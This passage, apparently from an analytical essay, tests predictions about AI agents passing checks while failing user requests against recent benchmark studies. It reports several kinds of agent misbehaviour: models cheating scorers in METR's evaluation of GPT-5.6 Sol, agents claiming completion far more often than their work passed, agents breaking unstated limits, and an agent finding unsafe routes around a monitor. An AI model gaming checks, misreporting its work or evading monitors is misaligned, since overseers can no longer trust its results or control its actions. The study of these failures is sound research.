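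Suppose the landlord answers the notice by offering to cut the rent by a fifth, and the tenant would rather stay. The success condition still tests whether the notice went out, so by that test the agent has finished. An engineer could write down the new requirement and start the argument again. The account doesn't help decide whether the agent should have raised the subject of rent before sending the notice, because no requirement mentioned rent at that point.

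## 2025 to 2026: the predictions set against results from agents

The tenant's agent is invented, but researchers have run real agents on thousands of tasks, withheld information from them, let them ask questions and had people judge their work. These experiments had other purposes, so they test some of the six predictions much better than others.

### Passed checks and failed requests

If the account is right, agents will often pass their checks but fail to meet the request because a domain assumption is false. Some of the largest reported gaps involve an agent's own claim that it has finished, which is different from passing a check.

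In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Li and colleagues gave seven models the 87 tasks of SkillsBench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to produce files, such as a web page that displays data. An evaluator program that the agents never saw then checked whether each result was correct. The agents claimed to have finished a task 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points more often than the evaluator passed their work.

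Nothing had checked these claims, so they show only that agents judge their own work badly. The figures also don't quite fit the paper's statement that every run ended in a claim. If every run had, the gap would equal the failure rate, as it does for three models. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed 47.1 per cent of the tasks and has a gap of 33.3 points. Its figures, and those of three other models, make sense only if some runs ended without a claim.

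The same paper provides a better test with its SpecHarness system, which uses a language model to turn the instructions into checks, reports the results to the agent so that it can make repairs, and accepts the work only when every mandatory check passes. The average pass rate rose from 61.1 to 73.1 per cent. But SpecHarness accepted work that the evaluator rejected in 78 of 609 runs (6.9 to 17.2 per cent, depending on the model). The evaluator rejected 164 runs, so nearly half of the failures had passed every mandatory check.

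Li and colleagues sorted the 164 failures by their immediate cause. In 35, the problem was a requirement that no mandatory check covered, and in 28 the evaluator disagreed with the checks. In the other 101, a check was still unmet, a check had broken down, or the agent had run out of attempts. SpecHarness should never accept a run in this last group, which leaves 63 failures to account for 78 acceptances, so the sorting is only a rough guide. It has no category for false beliefs about the world. The tasks take place inside a computer, where an agent can be wrong about far fewer things than in a tenancy.

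People can apply standards that no test includes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes). The pull requests were attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real bug reports that scores each fix with automated tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests.

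METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each change. It also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68 per cent. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so 34 per cent becomes 50. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below their pass rate on the tests.

The maintainers rejected changes that did not fix the reported problem, broke other code, or were badly written. The first two reasons partly fit the prediction, because someone had assumed that only a good fix would pass those tests. But faulty tests are known to let bad changes pass, and they are a weakness in the check rather than a mistake about the world. A badly written change fails a requirement that the tests did not check, so in Jackson and Zave's terms the fault is in R, not K. The 68 per cent figure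 also shows that maintainers can disagree about whether the same change is good enough, so a small part of any such gap may depend on which maintainers reviewed the changes.

Two other studies of code review are less informative. One, a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), measured trust in code changes and not whether they worked. Respondents were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human ones without further explanation, even when both had passed the automated checks. For changes meant to tidy code without altering its behaviour, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. The paper treats the difference as an upper limit because the question about AI always came second and mentioned an additional explanation.

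*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) lists the reasons maintainers gave for closing AI-written changes. They cited insufficient verification more often than build failures, and one category covers changes that did not fix the underlying problem. But maintainers closed most of the changes without comment, and the study isn't limited to changes that had passed tests.

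These results support the first half of the prediction, since work often passes its checks but still fails the people or the evaluator it was for. They do not yet support the second half. The causes researchers give are usually unstated requirements or weak tests, and benchmarks like these include few facts about the world that an agent could get wrong.

### What programs check and what they leave out

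The account also predicts that when an agent cannot observe what the user wants, a proxy or a stricter condition will take its place. SpecHarness shows how this happens. A check could become mandatory only if it used information the system could observe, applied a fixed criterion from the instructions, and gave the same answer for the same files.

The compiling model found 509 separate directions in the instructions for the 87 tasks. The researchers built 278 candidate checks, tried each one on good, bad and malformed work, and kept 250. Several directions can share one check, so dividing 250 by 509 doesn't give the share of directions that a program can check.

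The ambiguous or subjective directions remained only as advice. The prediction did not account for this possibility, in which a wish need not be replaced with anything. But SpecHarness still uses only the mandatory checks to determine when the task is finished, so it treats the checkable part of the instruction as the whole.

Li and colleagues also tested a variant of the system in which checks could block the work without first proving reliable, which made acceptance harder. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, under both the original rule and the variant. The variant reduced the share of runs that the system wrongly accepted from 6.9 to 5.7 per cent, but it also reduced the share that the evaluator passed from 85.1 to 79.3 per cent. Of the 62 tasks that the model had solved with no checks, it failed 2 under the original rule and 6 under the variant.

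Checking whether an agent followed its instructions sometimes takes judgement. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses a language model to judge whether a recorded run followed them. For an airline's customer-service agent, it extracted 68 rules about what the agent may write and 36 about the order of its actions. A program could check whether the agent made one tool call at a time, but it could not easily decide whether a sentence breaks the rule against subjective comments.

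In one example, a customer with seven reservations asks the agent to find clashes and cancel the duplicates. The agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cancels the right two. The benchmark gives it a perfect score of 1.0 because the database and the final message are correct. AgentPex gives it 85 out of 100 because it told the customer that her itinerary now made more sense, combined a message with a tool call four times, and did not look at the reservations again after cancelling them.

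The benchmark's score is a proxy in the predicted sense, because the final state of the database stands in for everything the airline wanted. The faults it missed here are minor, though. The agent skipped a second look at the reservations, but that step came from a plan AgentPex had generated, so the agent may not have broken any of the airline's rules. The skipped step is still the most interesting one for this account, because the agent assumed that a successful call had changed the database. This time the assumption was true.

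In their survey, Dantas and colleagues give two more reasons to be careful with proxy checks. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. In another study, a monitor blocked 94 per cent of an agent's unsafe actions, but in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5 per cent of its tasks both safely and correctly, because it found other unsafe routes. Whether each action passes is therefore a poor proxy for whether the task goes well, though Dantas and colleagues say this result needs independent replication.

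Benchmark designers make the same kind of substitution when they choose tasks. For *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) began with 122 software jobs that clients had paid for on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. They kept 100 that they could reproduce on their own computers and score with tests, and left out design work that is hard to judge objectively. A success rate on the remaining jobs therefore covers only requests whose results a program can judge.

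### Facts about the setting

The account predicts that facts about the setting will help where rewording the goal does not. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It adapts 48 computer tasks from two existing benchmarks and has seven versions of each. One version gives the agent everything it needs, and in the other six the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing.

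Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A harness is the program that runs a model's tools and decides what text it receives. Each run had two scores, one for whether the agent completed the intended task and one for whether it stayed within the intended limits, including limits that its version no longer mentioned.

| What the agent's version lacked | Task completed | Task completed within all limits |
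|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% |

Context is the category closest to domain assumptions. In a task about a sales report, the full version identifies the authoritative source of the data. The ambiguous version mentions only the available sources, and the version with missing context also omits how to submit the report. Without the context, the agents' success rate fell from 76.5 to 19.4 per cent, which supports the claim that facts about the setting matter a great deal.

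Missing goals hurt the results even more. This doesn't contradict the prediction, which is about agents that already understand the goal. But the experiment can't confirm the prediction either, because no version leaves out the context and states the goal more emphatically. To test the prediction, researchers would need to add one sentence to the version without context, either a firmer statement of the goal or a fact such as which data source is current, and compare the results.

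The category isn't purely K, because how to submit a report is partly a fact about the setting and partly an instruction. Each run was also limited to 300 seconds. Agents without context used about 166,000 tokens (units of text) on average, compared with 107,000 for agents with full information, and some may still have been searching for the right source when their time ran out.

### Asking the user

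More tools should narrow the gap between passing and succeeding but not close it. An agent can get facts that only the user has by asking questions. *SWE-Clar* measures how much questions help on the 100 Upwork jobs, each of which a client had paid at least 4,000 dollars for.

The agent receives an incomplete request and may ask as many questions as it likes before it starts to build. A second model plays the client and answers from the full requirements, and a third checks each answer before the agent sees it. The agent then builds the software without further help, and succeeds only if the result passes every acceptance test. Two models also did the jobs without questions and with the complete requirements from the start:

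| Model | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62 per cent of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52 per cent for GLM-5.3 Flash. This is the clearest support for any of the six predictions, though the conditions favoured the agents. They had instructions to ask about critical details, and the client always had an answer. As Nuseibeh pointed out, a real client may not know what she wants until she sees it.

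In *SWE-Clar*, Li and colleagues also replaced clients' accounts and online services with local copies and made-up records. The copies behave as the task describes, so the experiment can't test the other part of the prediction, that each new tool brings its own assumption that its report matches the world.

Agents do not always ask questions when they can. In *AM-Bench* they could ask but got no reply, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much an answer would have helped. They replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked with the average result of the same model and harness on the full version of the task.

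| What was missing | Success observed | Success estimated with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 0.0% | 3.2% |

All three estimates are far below the 76.5 per cent that agents reached with full information, even though the method assumes that an answer supplies everything the agent lacked. The main reason is that agents seldom asked, especially about constraints. A missing constraint is harder to notice than a missing goal, because an instruction that leaves out a prohibition still looks complete.

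Asking more questions does not always help, either. *Asking What Matters* (2026) had agents question a simulated user before they worked on software tasks, and performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions rose. Extra questions can bring in irrelevant information or ask for things the user doesn't know. A model trained to choose its questions well matched GPT-5's performance of 36.8 per cent while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. So a tool that gives an agent access to new facts can also make its work worse, which the prediction did not allow for.

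### Scorers satisfied by unintended means

We should expect an agent that can change what its check relies on to sometimes pass by making one of the check's assumptions false. Agents have satisfied scorers in ways the designers did not intend, and in one recent case this made a measurement almost unusable. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

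METR reported that its long-task estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. It detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard harness. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR does not consider its test reliable at such lengths. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, though the finding is unfavorable to its model.

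The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours shows how far a passed check can be from a completed task when the agent's behaviour affects the check. This is consistent with the prediction but doesn't test it closely, because a rate of cheating includes every unintended way to satisfy a scorer, and making a domain assumption false is only one of them. The more specific claim was that such passes should stop when the agent can't write to anything the check reads. To test that, researchers would have to give the same model the same tasks with and without that access.

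A pass can also become outdated without any cheating. In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Li and colleagues made 248 changes to things that a check depended on, such as the content of a file, after the check had passed. When SpecHarness kept no record of which version it had checked, the old pass still counted every time. When it kept one, no outdated pass counted, and the agents repaired 218 of the 228 affected tasks. The researchers made the changes themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents make such changes, but it does show that an ordinary edit is enough to make a pass outdated if the check relies on nothing having changed since.

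### Checks with the same gaps as the instruction

Checks written from the same instructions that the agent receives should share their omissions. SpecHarness derives its checks from the agent's materials, while the evaluator's tests were written separately, so comparing the two shows what the instructions left out. Of the evaluator's 585 test functions, 573 covered something that the model compiling the checks had also found in the instructions, but only 406 matched closely in detail.

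On this evidence, the instructions omitted very little, and the checks missed details more often than whole topics. But SkillsBench is an easy case. Its tasks come with files and written guidance, and its tests would be unfair if they required something the task never mentioned. People who give agents one-sentence instructions are under no obligation to mention everything they want.

The same data allow a small test of whether a model's checks share its blind spots. GPT-5.6 Sol compiled the checks for all seven models, including itself. If shared misreadings were a serious problem, the checks should have missed its failures more often than other models' failures. They missed 6 of its 13 failures and 72 of the 151 from the other six models, which is about the same proportion. Thirteen failures are too few to settle the matter. The compiling and working sessions were also separate, which may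 matter because Konstantinou and colleagues found that a model writes worse tests when it can see its own faulty code.

*AM-Bench* provides stronger support for the prediction, although Huang and colleagues did not ask any model to write a check. In the versions with missing constraints, agents completed the task in 77.5 per cent of runs and broke an unstated limit in every one of those. A perfect check of everything the instruction stated would therefore have passed those runs, but the user would have accepted none of them. Every completed run broke a limit partly because the designers had placed forbidden tools and data within reach. In ordinary work, an agent would sometimes respect an unstated limit by luck or common sense.

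A direct test would have one model write checks from the instruction alone and another write them from the instruction together with the files and records it refers to. An independent judge would decide which runs had failed, and the researchers could count how many of those failures each set of checks caught.

### Weak models, poor prompts and training

Agents can fail for reasons that have little to do with domain assumptions, the simplest being that the model isn't good enough. In *SWE-Clar*, a quarter or more of the jobs failed even with complete requirements, and GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models in the standard test, passed only 67 of 100. Each model also answered questions about the 512 separate requirements in the jobs. For 6.1 to 7.8 per cent of them, depending on the model, the model explained the requirement correctly and was missing no fact about the world, but its program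 failed the corresponding tests.

SpecHarness supports the same conclusion. Feedback from checks on material that the agents already had raised their average pass rate by 12 points, so poor execution had caused the failures that the feedback fixed.

Results from *AM-Bench* are harder to explain by model weakness alone. Of the five models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best with full information, but came fourth and fifth on average when something was ambiguous or missing. Carrying out a clear task and coping with an unclear one are apparently different skills.

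The two explanations also overlap, because stronger models tend to know more about the world. A better model might know German tenancy law, but not that a particular landlord changed letting agencies last summer. To separate weakness from missing knowledge, researchers need facts that no training data could contain. The artificial worlds described earlier, in which an agent has to discover the rules for dials and buttons, provide such facts.

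Another possibility is that people write poor prompts or choose the wrong harness. METR thinks better prompting could well fix many of the code quality problems its maintainers found. The models, unlike human developers, also had no chance to revise their work after a review. In *AM-Bench*, switching the harness from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised the average success of one DeepSeek model by 8.6 points and lowered that of GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.1.

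"Better prompting" covers different things, however. A prompt that tells the agent to follow the project's style adds to R, one that explains the notice rules in Germany adds to K, and one that tells the agent to be careful adds to neither. An experiment would have to report results for each kind separately, because if only the third kind helped, that would be evidence against the account.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests agents on 69 families of software operations tasks, each with 32 versions of the prompt that differ in how clear the instruction is. It records whether the agent acts on the wrong target or does more than the user asked. Two of the models run in two harnesses, which helps to separate the effect of the harness from that of the model.

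Training may also explain some of the behaviour. Rewarding a model for passing tests gives it no reason to ask whether the tests match the request, and may give it a reason to avoid questions that delay a result. *CLEAT* (2026) shows that developers can change this. Its agent, trained to clarify requests, asked a question on 85.6 per cent of underspecified instructions. In *AM-Bench*, which used different tasks and prompts, agents in three of the four harnesses asked in only about one run in ten, probably because the models lacked the habit of asking rather than the ability.

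The cheating that METR detected could fit this explanation as well as the fifth prediction. Access to the scorer lets a model pass in an unintended way, and training may make it more likely to do so. Testing differently trained models with the same access, and then one model with different access, would separate the effect of training from that of the environment.

The most useful experiment for the account as a whole would vary together the strength of the model, the wording of the goal, the facts supplied and whether the agent may ask questions. For every run, researchers would record whether the check passed and whether the requirement held. They would have the result of the check as soon as the agent stopped, but for the tenant's request they would have to wait until the end of March to learn whether the requirement held.
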